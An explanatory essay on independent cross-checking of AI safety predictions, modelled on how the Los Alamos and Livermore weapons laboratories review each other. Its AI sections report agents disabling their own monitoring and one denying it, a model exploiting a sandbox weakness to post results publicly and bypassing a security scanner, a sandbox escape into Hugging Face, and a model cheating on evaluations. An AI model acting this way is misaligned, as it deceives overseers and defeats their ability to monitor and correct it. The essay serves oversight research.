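# Independent peer laboratories and adversarial cross-checking of AI safety predictions

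## Predictions no one can test, and who could check them

Independent cross-checking is a safeguard for technical claims that no experiment can settle. A second organisation, able to do the same work as the first, looks for errors in the first one's claims. The American nuclear weapons laboratories have checked each other this way since the United States stopped explosive testing in 1992. In artificial intelligence (AI), the claims are safety predictions, meaning predictions of how a system will behave in conditions that nobody can try in advance. Frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, make these predictions.

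One such prediction is that a model used inside the company that developed it will not try to undermine the systems that monitor it. Developers now hand much of their coding and research to AI agents, models that carry out long tasks with software tools, and monitoring is one of the main ways they would notice an agent going wrong. The prediction has already failed at OpenAI. ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026) reported that OpenAI had disclosed that agents weakened its internal safety monitoring while carrying out tasks, and that one agent then denied it. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Admits Its AI Agents Disabled Internal Safety Alerts* reported that there were two such tasks, both coding jobs, and that OpenAI had no satisfying explanation. Without one, a clean record for the next model would be hard to interpret, because the cause may be gone or may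 not have come up yet.

### From training run to release

A large model starts as a network of numerical settings with random values. Training adjusts these settings until the network predicts the next fragment of text well across a very large collection of writing. Developers then train the model further to follow instructions and finish tasks, increasingly by reinforcement learning. In this method, the model attempts a task, a grader scores the attempt, and the training program adjusts the settings to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. Developers don't write the resulting behaviour line by line, so they have to test the model to find out how it behaves.

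Developers save copies of a model during training, called checkpoints, and checkpoints from the same run can behave differently. Apollo Research specialises in detecting deception by AI models. *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), from Apollo, mentions joint work with OpenAI in which models increasingly favoured what the grader wanted over what the user had asked for as reinforcement learning went on. A good result on an early checkpoint is therefore only indirect evidence about a later one.

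OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* describes three stages for a model. During research, the company keeps the model in a sandbox, a closed-off computing environment. In internal deployment, staff use it under close monitoring, and in external deployment, customers use it. An evaluation is a particular test of the model during one of these stages. External evaluators, organizations outside the developer that test its models or examine its safety claims, have mostly become involved near the end. According to *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026), the developer usually lets outsiders send tasks to a checkpoint over a remote interface before release.

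Test results can change how a developer handles a model. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* explains that in September 2026 the company concluded that its Astra model met the "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity in the company's own rules, the first model to do so, and therefore needed stronger safeguards. New tools, or further training for a special purpose, can also change what a model does after its release, and UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, favours testing at intervals throughout a model's life.

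### Why tests leave the prediction open

Whether an evaluation measures what a model can do or what it tends to do, the evaluator has to draw out the behaviour with well-chosen prompts, software tools and sometimes further training. This is called elicitation, and results depend heavily on it. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) cites a UK AISI test of hacking skill in which increasing the computing budget tenfold, from 10 million to 100 million tokens (fragments of text), improved performance by up to 59%. Scores were still climbing at the highest budget, so such a score is a lower bound on the model's ability. An evaluator's elicitation ceiling is the most it can draw out with the access, time and computing power it has been given. A determined user with more of all three may get further.

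Even a well-funded measurement can be unreliable. METR (2026), a non-profit that measures how far AI agents can work on their own, tried to estimate the "time horizon" of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which is the length of software task, in human working time, that the model completes half the time. Sol cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same tools, for instance by extracting hidden code that gave away the answer. The estimate was about 11 hours if cheating counted as failure and more than 270 hours if it counted as success. When METR excluded the cheating attempts, the estimate was 71 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 13 to 11,400 hours. METR considered none of these figures a robust measurement.

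Capability is arguably easier to measure than tendency, such as whether a model will tamper with its monitoring. A clean test result proves little about tendency. If evaluators run 1,000 test sessions and see no attempt, they can rule out only rates above about 3 in 1,000 at the usual 95% confidence level, because a model with that rate would still get through 1,000 sessions without an attempt about one time in twenty (0.997^1000 ≈ 0.05). Over a million sessions of real use, a rate just below that limit would mean nearly 3,000 attempts. This calculation also assumes that the test sessions resemble real use.

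OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes limited use by staff of a model built to work unattended for very long periods. The model was told to post its results only to the company's internal chat. It instead followed a conflicting instruction in the task materials, spent an hour finding a weakness in its sandbox, and posted the results on a public site. Earlier models had given up at that point. In another case it got round a security scanner and said openly that it was doing so. The existing evaluations had captured none of this, and OpenAI learned of it only through use. It responded sensibly by pausing access, building new tests from the failures, and adding monitoring of whole sequences of actions before it restored limited access.

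The model may also recognise that it is being tested, which is called evaluation awareness and can change its behaviour. Evaluators look for signs of this in the chain of thought, the reasoning text that a model writes before it answers or acts. Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access to Maintain State of the Art* (2026) reports an experiment in which researchers edited the chain of thought of OpenAI's o3 model. When they removed passages about being tested, the rate of covert actions rose from 13.2% to 24.2%. When they inserted such passages, it fell from 24.5% to 18.6%. Evaluation awareness therefore affected behaviour, at least in that model. Reading the chain of thought also misses some of this awareness. Anthropic examined the internal activity of its Mythos Preview model and found signs of unspoken awareness at a rate of 6.5%, compared with 0.8% for awareness the model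 put into words.

Outside testers can also miss a danger because of when or where it arises. In July 2026 OpenAI models escaped their sandbox during internal testing and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) points out that tests of the final checkpoint could not have caught this, since it happened much earlier in development. The monitoring prediction also depends on the monitors. METR examined Anthropic's and found that changing a single setting could cause agents' activity to be misclassified and make it much less likely to be monitored. Questioning the model from outside would not have revealed this flaw. According to Charnock and colleagues, METR thought it very hard to spot without specific knowledge of Anthropic's infrastructure.

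In its work on Sol, METR took some reassurance from the model's visible misbehaviour, because OpenAI had detected and reported it, which suggested that worse tendencies would show up too. If a later model misbehaved much less, METR could become more worried, since the model might have learned to evade detection. METR considered it impossible to tell good behaviour from good concealment in a test before release without deep access to the developer's internal systems.

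Developers have therefore begun to argue for their predictions as well as test them. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Aviation and nuclear power rely on such arguments; for AI, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* calls them an "aspirational north star". The plan for Apollo's current work at OpenAI gives some idea of what a case for the monitoring prediction would contain. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes the four claims that Apollo will assess:

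- Training did not give models an incentive to subvert safeguards.
- Strong evaluations and red teaming (attacks by a group assigned to challenge the system) do not bring subversion out.
- Models have not attempted subversion during internal use.
- The reasoning behind subversion would be detectable.

The claim about internal use depends on the claim about detectability, because a record with no attempts in it means little if attempts would leave no trace. A critic of the argument would do well to challenge the detectability claim first.

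### Who could do the checking

Governments have set up institutes for this kind of work, including UK AISI and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which is part of the Department of Commerce. The institutes depend on developers' permission to test models before release, so they lack an inspector's powers. UK AISI found an attack pattern that got past the safeguards of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 across a range of malicious requests. OpenAI said it had dealt with the problem, but the institute could not properly test the final version to confirm this, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026).

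Third-party evaluators are private organisations such as METR, Apollo and Transluce, a non-profit research laboratory that studies model behaviour. Until 2026 they worked almost entirely from outside the developers. In March of that year METR placed one staff member at Anthropic for three weeks. This was the first embedded assessment, in which outsiders work inside the developer with access to some of its internal systems, records and staff. In November OpenAI announced pilots with METR, Apollo, Transluce and Goodfire, a company that analyses the internal workings of models, in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Apollo is sending six people for four months.

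Rival developers are the remaining candidates. In 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran their own safety tests on the other's models. OpenAI cautioned that differences in access, and each company's familiarity with its own models, made exact comparisons difficult. VentureBeat quoted Anthropic as saying that the companies compared notes because there are too many possible test scenarios for any single team to explore. A rival has the necessary skills and computers, but it also has a commercial interest in the result, which could make it harsh, or lenient if it expects the same treatment in return.

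### The argument for a second laboratory

The case for a second laboratory has three premises:

1. Developers act on safety predictions that tests cannot settle, and some of these are wrong in ways the developer does not notice.
2. A checker can find some of the errors if it is competent, independent, charged to challenge, able to see the evidence and free to report.
3. Several checkers find more than one does, but only if they do not share their errors.

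METR spent three weeks at Anthropic and found several previously unknown vulnerabilities, which lends some support to the idea that developers overlook things. The rest of the argument is less secure, and later sections test each premise and condition.

A competent peer can do the work it reviews, not just read a report critically, and for frontier AI that may take resources few outsiders have. OpenAI wanted to know how dangerous its open model gpt-oss could become if misused, so it retrained the model to bring out its most dangerous capabilities. *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (OpenAI, 2025) explains that the company asked outsiders to review the method and results because the infrastructure to repeat the experiment is uncommon outside the major laboratories. The reviewers still got OpenAI to change its method. Apollo Research concedes that developers know far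 more about their own training runs than outsiders feasibly could, but adds that detecting scheming requires skills that building models does not.

Independence means freedom from the developer's money, orders, evidence and methods, and a checker can be free of one of these but not the others. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says that Transluce is taking no payment for the pilot, but that OpenAI pays for the computing, approves the staff and decides on requests for more access.

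A checker also needs an adversarial task, which is to try to show that the claim is wrong. Someone doing that will look in different places from someone the developer has asked for a second opinion. In 2025, OpenAI described outside assessments as a way to confirm claims or add evidence to them. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*, reports that the company later published four areas and seven principles for assessors. One principle gives OpenAI time to fix the problems they find before publication. When a developer picks the questions, it will tend to pick ones it has already thought of, even if it has nothing to hide.

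A checker also has to see the evidence. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised outside evaluators "employee-like access" in September 2026. The pilots offer less, according to critics in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, said that only two of the four organisations seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that no standards for such work exist yet and that it expects to deepen the arrangements.

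Even a sound check can fail at the last stage if the checker is not free to report its findings. METR published its findings on Sol only after OpenAI's communications and legal teams had approved the text. METR says it changed no conclusions, but also that the public should not treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight, because OpenAI had the legal right to block conclusions that rested on non-public information. Transluce may not publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, which are the models the monitoring prediction concerns. Its unredacted findings will go to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board.

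Suppose all five conditions hold and two checkers each miss a given kind of flaw three times in ten. If their errors are unrelated, both will miss it about one time in eleven. If they always miss the same flaws, the second checker adds nothing, however competent and honest it is. The organisations now entering OpenAI have different specialities, which should help. But they will draw much of their evidence from OpenAI's records, and a gap in those records could lead all of them to the same mistake.

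## How the American weapons laboratories check each other

Since 1952 the United States has had two laboratories that can each design a nuclear weapon. Los Alamos, in New Mexico, built the first atomic bombs during the Second World War. Livermore, in California, began as its competitor. For forty years the two competed over designs, and explosive tests showed which designs worked. Since the tests stopped, each laboratory has examined the other's weapons with its own methods.

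### Competitors with a common judge

The physicist Edward Teller and others wanted a second laboratory because they thought Los Alamos was doing too little to develop a hydrogen bomb. The National Academies' *Peer Review and Design Competition in the NNSA National Security Laboratories* (2015) adds that a second laboratory reduced the risk of blind spots in a single group of designers. (The NNSA is the National Nuclear Security Administration, the Department of Energy agency that now oversees the laboratories.) The second laboratory, Livermore, was to pursue designs deliberately different from those at Los Alamos. Its first few designs failed in tests in 1953 and 1954, but by 1955 its designs were starting to succeed.

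*Creating the Nuclear Weapons Laboratory at Livermore* (Hacker, 1993) describes a less tidy founding than the story of Teller's campaign suggests. Physicists from Berkeley were already building a giant particle accelerator at the site, and another Berkeley team had made measurements at a nuclear test in the Pacific in 1951. Robert Oppenheimer, who had led Los Alamos during the war, and Gordon Dean, chairman of the Atomic Energy Commission, both changed their minds about a second laboratory. They later testified that one reason was that experienced young Berkeley physicists were available to staff a facility that already existed.

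The United States carried out more than a thousand nuclear tests between 1945 and 1992, and the two laboratories held more than 50 formal design competitions during the Cold War. They reviewed each other's work only occasionally, especially after a test failed. Review was less necessary because a test was, as the National Academies put it, "in some sense the ultimate 'peer review'" of a design.

Nuclear tests alone could not settle whether a weapon met its military requirements, according to George Miller, a weapons designer who became Livermore's director in 2006. In *Stockpile Stewardship and Nuclear Testing* (2025), he points out that designers almost never tested a stockpile weapon in anything like the way the military would use it. They ran too few tests to estimate reliability statistically. Instruments could rarely show what had happened inside the device, so designers had to work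 that out from simulations. Certification, the laboratory's formal finding that a weapon meets its military requirements, therefore always depended on expert judgement. Still, a failed test could show that a designer was wrong, whatever the designer's colleagues believed.

The last test, Divider, took place on 23 September 1992 (Wallace 2018, *Developing the Annual Assessment*). The halt is a national policy and could be reversed, since the Senate voted in 1999 to reject the treaty banning all nuclear tests. In 2025 President Trump ordered the testing of nuclear weapons "on an equal basis" with other countries. *A Return to Nuclear Testing* (Lewis and Stein 2025) discusses the confusion over whether this meant nuclear explosions or tests of missiles and other delivery systems. In September 2026 the NNSA set off an underground explosion in Nevada that used only chemical explosives (NNSA 2026).

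### What the annual assessment asks

Stockpile stewardship replaced nuclear tests with computer simulation, experiments that produce no nuclear yield, and the records of past tests. On 11 August 1995 President Clinton announced that the United States would seek a test ban, and he ordered a yearly report on whether the country's nuclear weapons remained safe and reliable. *The Annual Assessment Reporting Process* (Shalles, 2020) describes the escape clause that came with the announcement. If the government could no longer certify a weapon type critical to the deterrent, the president would be prepared to leave the treaty and resume testing. The annual assessment became the regular check on whether any weapon had reached that point.

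The directors of the Los Alamos, Livermore and Sandia laboratories answer the question. Los Alamos and Livermore are responsible for the nuclear explosive package, the part that produces the nuclear explosion. Sandia engineers the non-nuclear parts, such as the arming and firing system. The commander of US Strategic Command, which is responsible for the strategic nuclear forces, makes a separate assessment with advice from a panel of mostly retired weapons experts.

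*Nuclear Weapons* (2007), by Congress's audit agency, GAO, distinguishes the annual assessment from certification. A warhead stays certified until the laboratory withdraws the certificate or the military retires the weapon. Each year the laboratory directors assess whether it still meets the standards it was originally certified to meet. The cycle takes about 14 months, so it would be too slow to serve as a warning system. If a problem urgently required a nuclear test, officials would tell the president and Congress at once.

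Much of the evidence comes from surveillance, in which staff pick weapons at random from the stockpile, take them apart, and inspect and test the pieces. For the nuclear package, the laboratories also use a method called quantification of margins and uncertainties. They list the factors most critical to a weapon's performance and estimate a margin and an uncertainty for each. The margin is the distance between the factor's expected value and the point of failure, and the uncertainty is how far wrong that estimate could be. The margin has to be sufficiently larger than the uncertainty.

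Suppose some quantity must reach 100 for the weapon to work, and a simulation predicts 120, a margin of 20. The weapon looks sound if the uncertainty is 5, but it may well fail if the uncertainty is 25. The margin and the uncertainty both depend heavily on the simulation, and the laboratories can no longer correct them by exploding a weapon in a test. A reviewer who can only read the calculation may find a mistake in it, but somebody has to do another reasonable calculation to find out whether it would give 105.

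### Two full teams for one warhead

The laboratories first seriously attempted this with the W76, a Los Alamos warhead for the Navy's submarine-launched missiles. Two teams carried out a "dual revalidation" in 1996 and 1997, one from Los Alamos and Sandia's main site in Albuquerque, and the other from Livermore and Sandia's smaller site nearby. Each team independently reviewed the warhead's design, test history and surveillance record, and judged whether it could still meet its military requirements. The results helped determine which parts needed replacing in the warhead's coming refurbishment.

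The National Academies describe the exercise as intellectually competitive and as the first intensive peer review of a weapon after testing stopped. The teams were not completely separate, because both drew their specialists in Sandia's components mainly from Albuquerque. Even so, this was probably the purest form of cross-checking the laboratories have tried, because each team did the whole job.

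The laboratories did not repeat the full double review. They replaced it with smaller, less formal reviews because people found those less cumbersome. This explanation is plausible, since the stockpile still had nine weapon types in 2007 and a full double review of each would have occupied a large share of the designers also needed to maintain them.

In 2001 the government assigned Livermore to refurbish the nuclear package in the W80, a cruise missile warhead that Los Alamos had designed. This was the first time a laboratory had taken over the continuing evaluation of a weapon it had not designed. Livermore had to "baseline" the W80, which means building a computer model that reproduces the results of the weapon's past tests closely enough to be useful. Any laboratory must do this before it can check a weapon in depth, and it can reuse the model in later years. Los Alamos then reviewed Livermore's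 work several times.

### Red teams and validation teams

Congress wrote the annual assessment into law in the defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2003 and also required red teams. The head of each laboratory must appoint at least one, which must include experts from both of the other laboratories. The team must review the laboratory's assessments, "subject such matters to challenge", and report its findings to the head.

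GAO found that red team members could interview employees without telling management first. Some members were retired staff, which officials thought made them more independent. But the teams had no separate budgets and no resources to run experiments or collect data. They questioned the people responsible for the technical work and made recommendations. Such a team can expose a weak assumption but cannot produce its own estimate of the margin. The outside reviewers of OpenAI's gpt-oss experiment were in a similar position.

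The act for fiscal year 2010 authorised a stronger kind of check, the dual validation team. The U.S. Code's *Annual Assessments and Reports to the President and Congress* sets four conditions for one:

- Its members are weapons experts from the laboratory "that does not have lead responsibility" for the warhead.
- It has access to "all surveillance and underground test data for all stockpile systems".
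- It uses the relevant data to "conduct independent calculations".
- It must "pursue independent experiments" to support its evaluation.

The access covers every weapon in the stockpile, including those the team is not reviewing. A team needs many past tests to find out whether it can trust its own simulation, and a handful of results from one warhead would not be enough.

Red teams are compulsory, but validation teams are left to the head of the NNSA, who "may" establish them. The red teams must also challenge whatever these visiting teams produce, including their calculations.

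Section 3111 of the *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026* (2025) moved these rules from section 2525 of title 50 of the U.S. Code, which older documents cite, to section 6117 of title 10. The passages on red teams and validation teams did not change, and the act keeps existing orders and contracts in force.

### How INWAP works

The laboratories had started on something similar before Congress acted. In 2008 the directors of Los Alamos and Livermore, together with the NNSA, began the Independent Nuclear Weapons Assessment Process, or INWAP, which Congress then authorised and funded. According to Shalles, "Independent Nuclear Weapons Assessment Team" is simply the later name for a dual validation team. The National Academies describe the procedure, which has four steps:

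1. The director responsible for a weapon specifies issues about its safety, reliability and effectiveness.
2. A team at the other laboratory simulates the weapon's performance with its own models and tools, and compares the results with the military requirements.
3. The team reports directly to the director who asked for the assessment.
4. The director's own designers respond, and the director takes both the assessment and the response into account in the annual letter to the government.

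The first step is a weakness because the director who chooses the issues may leave out one that nobody at the laboratory has thought of. A developer that writes the questions for its assessors may do the same. A red team can partly make up for this, since it reviews the director's whole assessment.

INWAP also keeps the stakes low, because no funding depends on the results, which go to the director to inform a judgement. Current and former directors told the National Academies that INWAP works partly because neither laboratory wins or loses. An earlier contest between the laboratories to design a replacement warhead had left lasting resentment.

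Sandia has no equivalent partner, because no other American organisation matches its full range of expertise. It can test most of its components without a nuclear explosion, so it depends less on simulation. Its main standing check is an in-house team that reports to the director and has no outside members. Cross-checking between laboratories is therefore strongest for the nuclear package, where direct testing is impossible and two complete design laboratories exist.

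### Why the two laboratories keep separate codes

A simulation of a nuclear weapon consists mainly of physical models and a computer code. The models include plutonium's equation of state, which relates the metal's pressure, density and temperature. The code solves the models' equations approximately, because nobody can solve them exactly. Designers make choices about both the models and the code, and a result may depend more on those choices than on the weapon.

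Los Alamos and Livermore use different codes and different equations of state for plutonium, which they develop by fundamentally different approaches. When two teams with different assumptions reach similar answers, both laboratories tend to trust the result. When the answers differ, the teams look for the reason. According to the National Academies, this has improved the laboratories' understanding of how to model the weapons.

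Each laboratory's prediction equals the true value plus an error that both laboratories share, *c*, and an error of its own, *e*₁ or *e*₂. Subtracting one prediction from the other cancels the true value and *c*, leaving only the difference between the separate errors, *e*₁ − *e*₂. The comparison can therefore reveal the separate errors but never the shared one. If both laboratories ran the same code, its faults would be part of *c*, and their predictions could agree closely while both were wrong. With separate codes, some of those faults affect only one laboratory's prediction, so they show up as disagreements.

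The laboratories cannot remove all of their shared error, because both check their simulations against the same historical tests. Miller notes that there may be several assessments of the stockpile but "there is only one set of data". If the old tests never covered some effect of ageing, neither laboratory can find it in the data. Experiments on aged materials can fill part of the gap, which is a good reason for the law to call for experiments as well as calculations from validation teams.

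The laboratories could also become less separate. Staff move between them, and the Department of Energy has encouraged them to cooperate, including by sharing codes and ways of analysing results. Some observers told the National Academies that this might compromise the laboratories' independence. The report advised the directors to watch who sits on review panels. That seems a modest remedy, since even a well-chosen panel from both laboratories could rely on a single code.

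### A year in the life of the W76

Shalles's account, written at Los Alamos in 2020, gives the dates for the weapons in that laboratory's care. Four Livermore teams assess them, one each for the B61 bomb and the W76, W78 and W88 warheads. For the W76, the cycle runs as follows:

| When | What happens |
|---|---|
| January | The NNSA sends Los Alamos its instructions and a detailed plan |
| February | The Los Alamos director charters the red team |
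| Mid-March | Los Alamos managers review a first full draft of the W76 report |
| April | Livermore's team gives a preliminary report to the Los Alamos technical staff; at the end of the month, Livermore, Sandia, the NNSA and military representatives review a second draft of the W76 report |
| June | Strategic Command holds its own assessment meeting |
| July | Livermore's team reports to the Los Alamos deputy director for weapons; Los Alamos and Sandia issue the final W76 report |
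| August | Livermore's team briefs the Los Alamos director; the red team submits its written report |
| By 30 September | The director signs the annual letter |
| By 1 December | The commander of Strategic Command signs a separate letter |
| December | Livermore's team delivers its written report |
| By 1 February | The president receives the letters, with a report from the secretaries of Energy and Defense |
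| By 15 March | The president forwards them to Congress |

The W76 report summarises what the laboratory already knows from surveillance, simulation and other work during the year, and contains no new calculations or experiments. Shalles remarks that the reporting process does not strictly include peer review between the laboratories, although the report summarises any such reviews from the previous year. A second laboratory does new calculations for INWAP and for some of the other reviews. Each laboratory takes part in about 800 weapons-related reviews a year, roughly half of them internal.

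Los Alamos's technical staff see Livermore's preliminary findings about four months before their director hears the briefing. This gives them time to correct misunderstandings and run further calculations, but also to prepare a defence. The director still hears from the Livermore team in person at the briefing.

The end of the cycle is more awkward because Livermore's written report arrives in December, after the director has signed the letter that summarises its findings. The director must rely instead on the August briefing and the earlier reports to Los Alamos staff. A serious disagreement would presumably come out in the briefing, but a qualification that appears only in the written report might have to wait for the next year's letter.

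### Getting a challenge past the director

Both kinds of team report to the head of the laboratory whose work they have criticised. The head has the authority to act on a finding, but also has a reputation to protect and could quietly set it aside. In 2007 a Los Alamos official told GAO that the laboratory's red team reported its findings only to the director and senior weapons managers, whereas Livermore and Sandia shared theirs more widely with staff.

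The law deals with this by requiring the director's letter to summarise the red team's findings and recommendations concisely and to discuss them. The letter must also summarise the results of any validation team's evaluation. A director can reject a criticism, but the people above the director should still learn about it. The director must also disclose anything that made it harder to assess the weapons accurately.

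Other rules protect the letter after it leaves the laboratory. The two secretaries may add comments, but they must pass each letter to the president "without change". Terry Wallace, writing as director of Los Alamos, confirmed that nobody could alter the letter's specifics after the laboratory issued it. If the president fails to forward the letters to Congress by 15 March, the laboratory heads and the commander must brief the congressional defence committees by 30 March.

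Disagreements do reach Congress. The summary that accompanied the 2005 letters highlighted one between the Los Alamos and Livermore directors over whether their scientific tools were adequate, and another between the laboratory directors and the commander of Strategic Command over the long-term need for nuclear tests. Congressional staff told GAO that the summary was useful for spotting such issues.

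The protection is limited because the director writes the summary of the challengers' work, and the law does not require the director to attach their full reports. The law requires a discussion of a red team's work but not of a validation team's. The submissions to the president and Congress are also classified, so outsiders cannot compare a summary with the findings behind it.

Mark Schneider, who wants nuclear testing to resume, makes a broader objection, quoted by Miller, that certification has become "a quasi-political exercise" and that the laboratories have developed vested interests. Miller rejects this and says that, in his experience, the reviewers were true peers who had done their own work and examined every assumption intensely. As a former director, Miller is well informed but also an interested party. But he also names overconfidence as the main risk at the laboratories, and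 suggests that an outside panel with access to all the classified data should review the basis for confidence in the stockpile. The most recent such study dates from 1999.

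## What the laboratories' reviews caught and missed

The main public evidence on how well this checking works is a 2015 National Academies study, which Congress ordered and the NNSA supported. The committee judged peer review at the three laboratories "healthy and robust". It found few cases in which a review had led to a major change of course, and no clear case in which reviewers had missed a problem.

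### A short list of catches

Those cases are few compared with the roughly 800 reviews that each laboratory takes part in every year. The laboratories estimated that figure themselves, and they did not all count the same things. At Los Alamos and Livermore, roughly a quarter of the reviews include someone from elsewhere in the weapons complex, and another quarter include someone from outside it.

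The National Academies committee gave two reasons for the short list. The design teams are good and usually get things right, and much of the benefit of review comes before it starts, because designers who have to defend a calculation rerun it and notice when something looks wrong. The committee thought designers were more likely than reviewers to find the designers' mistakes. If so, a count of the mistakes reviewers catch understates the value of review, and even a checker less capable than the designers may help by making them prepare for hard questions.

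The reviews may also look more effective than they were, because the laboratories supplied the examples, much of the detail is classified, and the study includes no count of missed errors. Without explosive tests, a flaw that both designers and reviewers overlooked might leave no sign.

Tests once gave some idea of how common such flaws were. Miller, Brown and Alonso reported in *Report to Congress on Stockpile Reliability, Weapon Remanufacture* (1987) that a third of the weapon designs added to the stockpile since 1958 had needed nuclear tests after deployment to resolve problems. In three-quarters of those cases, or about one design in four overall, a test had revealed the problem after experts had judged the weapon reliable. Two fairly recent warheads, the W68 and the W84, had produced lower yields than experienced designers predicted, and the designers could not explain why.

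Livermore wrote that report to argue against further limits on testing. Its count includes ageing and new safety concerns as well as expert error, and it predates today's simulations and cross-checks. It is still the closest thing to an error rate in the public evidence, and the rate is not small.

The National Academies argue that nuclear tests would have caught few, if any, of the problems in their examples, because a test may show that a weapon failed without showing why. Both accounts can be right if tests and reviews catch different faults. If so, a good record of review does not show that review now catches the faults that tests used to catch.

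### Two equations for one metal

Los Alamos and Livermore had long disagreed about plutonium's equation of state, which each derives in its own way. They resolved some of their disagreements by examining where each approach fitted the experimental data and where it did not. According to the National Academies, this gave the laboratories a deeper joint understanding of the metal and reduced the uncertainty in their simulations.

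Each laboratory still had its own equation afterwards, rather than a shared one. The laboratories knew where to look because their equations disagreed, but they needed data to settle the disagreement. The public account leaves out how far apart the two equations were and whether the difference mattered for any particular warhead, so it is hard to judge how serious an error the comparison prevented.

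### An error in a safety signal

In Sandia's example, which is more clear-cut, staff made a mathematical error in work on a safety signal in a weapon's arming, fuzing and firing system. The title of Sandia's presentation to the committee refers to "unique signals", which are patterns that an accident, such as a fire or a stray current, is very unlikely to reproduce. In-house reviews missed the error, but a reviewer from the Atomic Weapons Establishment, Britain's nuclear weapons laboratory, caught it despite never having worked on weapons systems. The Air Force then made changes to reduce the problem.

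The reviewer needed mathematical skill and access to the reasoning, but apparently not a second laboratory like Sandia. Similarly, a capable outsider can find some errors in a safety prediction by reading carefully.

The case is also relevant to Sandia's lack of a full American peer. The committee found that Sandia only occasionally involved outside experts in its reviews of components and subsystems, although its written guidance, finalised that same month, called for broad outside participation. The National Academies warned that a panel of only insiders may be too close to a technology to see its subtle weaknesses.

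### How long a pit lasts

The longest-running dispute concerns the pit, the plutonium core that conventional explosives compress to start the nuclear explosion. Plutonium slowly damages itself as it decays. Each decaying atom throws out a helium nucleus, and the uranium atom left behind recoils and knocks thousands of neighbouring atoms out of place. Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory's *U.S. Weapons Plutonium Aging Gracefully* (2007) explains that about 90% of the displaced atoms return to a normal position almost at once. The helium, however, builds up. Steels in nuclear reactors can swell under similar damage, and scientists feared that pits might also swell and lose their shape.

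The two laboratories disagreed about how much ageing mattered. The National Academies report that someone with experience of nuclear fuel, but not of weapons, suggested an approach that improved their understanding, and that both laboratories adopted it. The committee heard this from Livermore staff, and its report neither names the person nor describes the approach. A fuel specialist could plausibly have known things about radiation damage that weapons designers did not. But when both laboratories use the same method, any fault in it becomes a shared error.

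Starting in 1997, the laboratories worked together on a $100 million study of how plutonium ages. To simulate decades of ageing, they added 7.5% plutonium-238 to weapons plutonium. Plutonium-238 decays much faster, so damage built up 16 times as quickly. After five years these samples were equivalent to 80-year-old plutonium, and they showed no sign of the feared swelling. In 2006 the laboratories estimated that most pits would last at least 85 years, up from earlier estimates of 45 to 60. The oldest pits in the stockpile date from 1978, so the new estimate moved their earliest expiry from between 2023 and 2038 to 2063.

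JASON, an independent panel of scientists that advises the US government, reviewed the work. The panel concluded in *Pit Lifetime* (Hemley, Meiron and colleagues, 2007) that most pit types had minimum lifetimes of more than 100 years. But its top recommendation was further peer review of the estimates, because several weapons needed more detailed analysis.

The difficulty lies in the definition of a lifetime. A pit reaches the end of its life when the weapon's margin has shrunk to the size of the uncertainty. If the margin starts at *M*₀, the uncertainty stays at *U*₀, and ageing removes an amount *S* from the margin each year, then

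lifetime = (*M*₀ − *U*₀) / *S*.

Suppose the margin is 20, the uncertainty is 5 and ageing reduces the margin by 0.1 a year. The pit would then last 150 years. If one laboratory put the uncertainty at 18 and another put it at 19, they would estimate lifetimes of 20 and 10 years, even if they agreed completely about the plutonium. In practice the uncertainty also grows with time, because nobody knows *S* exactly. Hemley and colleagues noted that different ways of handling errors give different answers for weapons with low margins.

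The apparent agreement of 2006 did not last. Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory (2012) reported greater confidence that pits would work for up to 150 years. Los Alamos was more cautious in a letter reproduced by the Los Alamos Study Group (2012), a watchdog organisation that had publicised the result. Los Alamos pointed out that Livermore had studied small samples under ordinary conditions, and that the lifetime of plutonium and the lifetime of a pit "are two different things entirely".

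By 2018 the earlier review was itself in dispute. Physics Today's *Concerns about aging plutonium drive need for new weapon cores* (2018) quoted Terry Wallace, then director of Los Alamos, as disagreeing "significantly" with JASON's findings. Siegfried Hecker, a plutonium expert and former Los Alamos director, said that scientists at both laboratories had been pressured to reach a consensus that JASON could review, and that this left key questions unresolved. He also said that Los Alamos researchers had since reinterpreted old underground tests in a way that suggested revising the lifetimes. JASON had thought the laboratories had already learned everything they could about ageing from those tests.

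If Hecker's account is correct, the arrangement failed seriously, because JASON was reviewing a partly negotiated answer instead of two independent ones. But this is one person's account, and the public record does not settle it. The case also complicates the National Academies' verdict, because two of JASON's reviewers, John Cornwall and David Hammer, later sat on the committee that listed pit ageing among the successes of peer review.

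Later assessments have criticized the research effort but have not found an urgent problem with the weapons. In a 2019 letter, which NNSA (2020) forwarded to Congress, JASON said the laboratories had given ageing studies too little priority. It also warned that the laboratories' codes might be outside their "domain of validity" when applied to aged pits. JASON recommended keeping a variety of weapon types and ages, so that one ageing problem would be less likely to affect the whole stockpile. GAO added in 2024 that the pits now in the stockpile are older than any evaluated in underground tests. NNSA has a ten-year research plan, budgeted at about $1 billion, to fill that gap.

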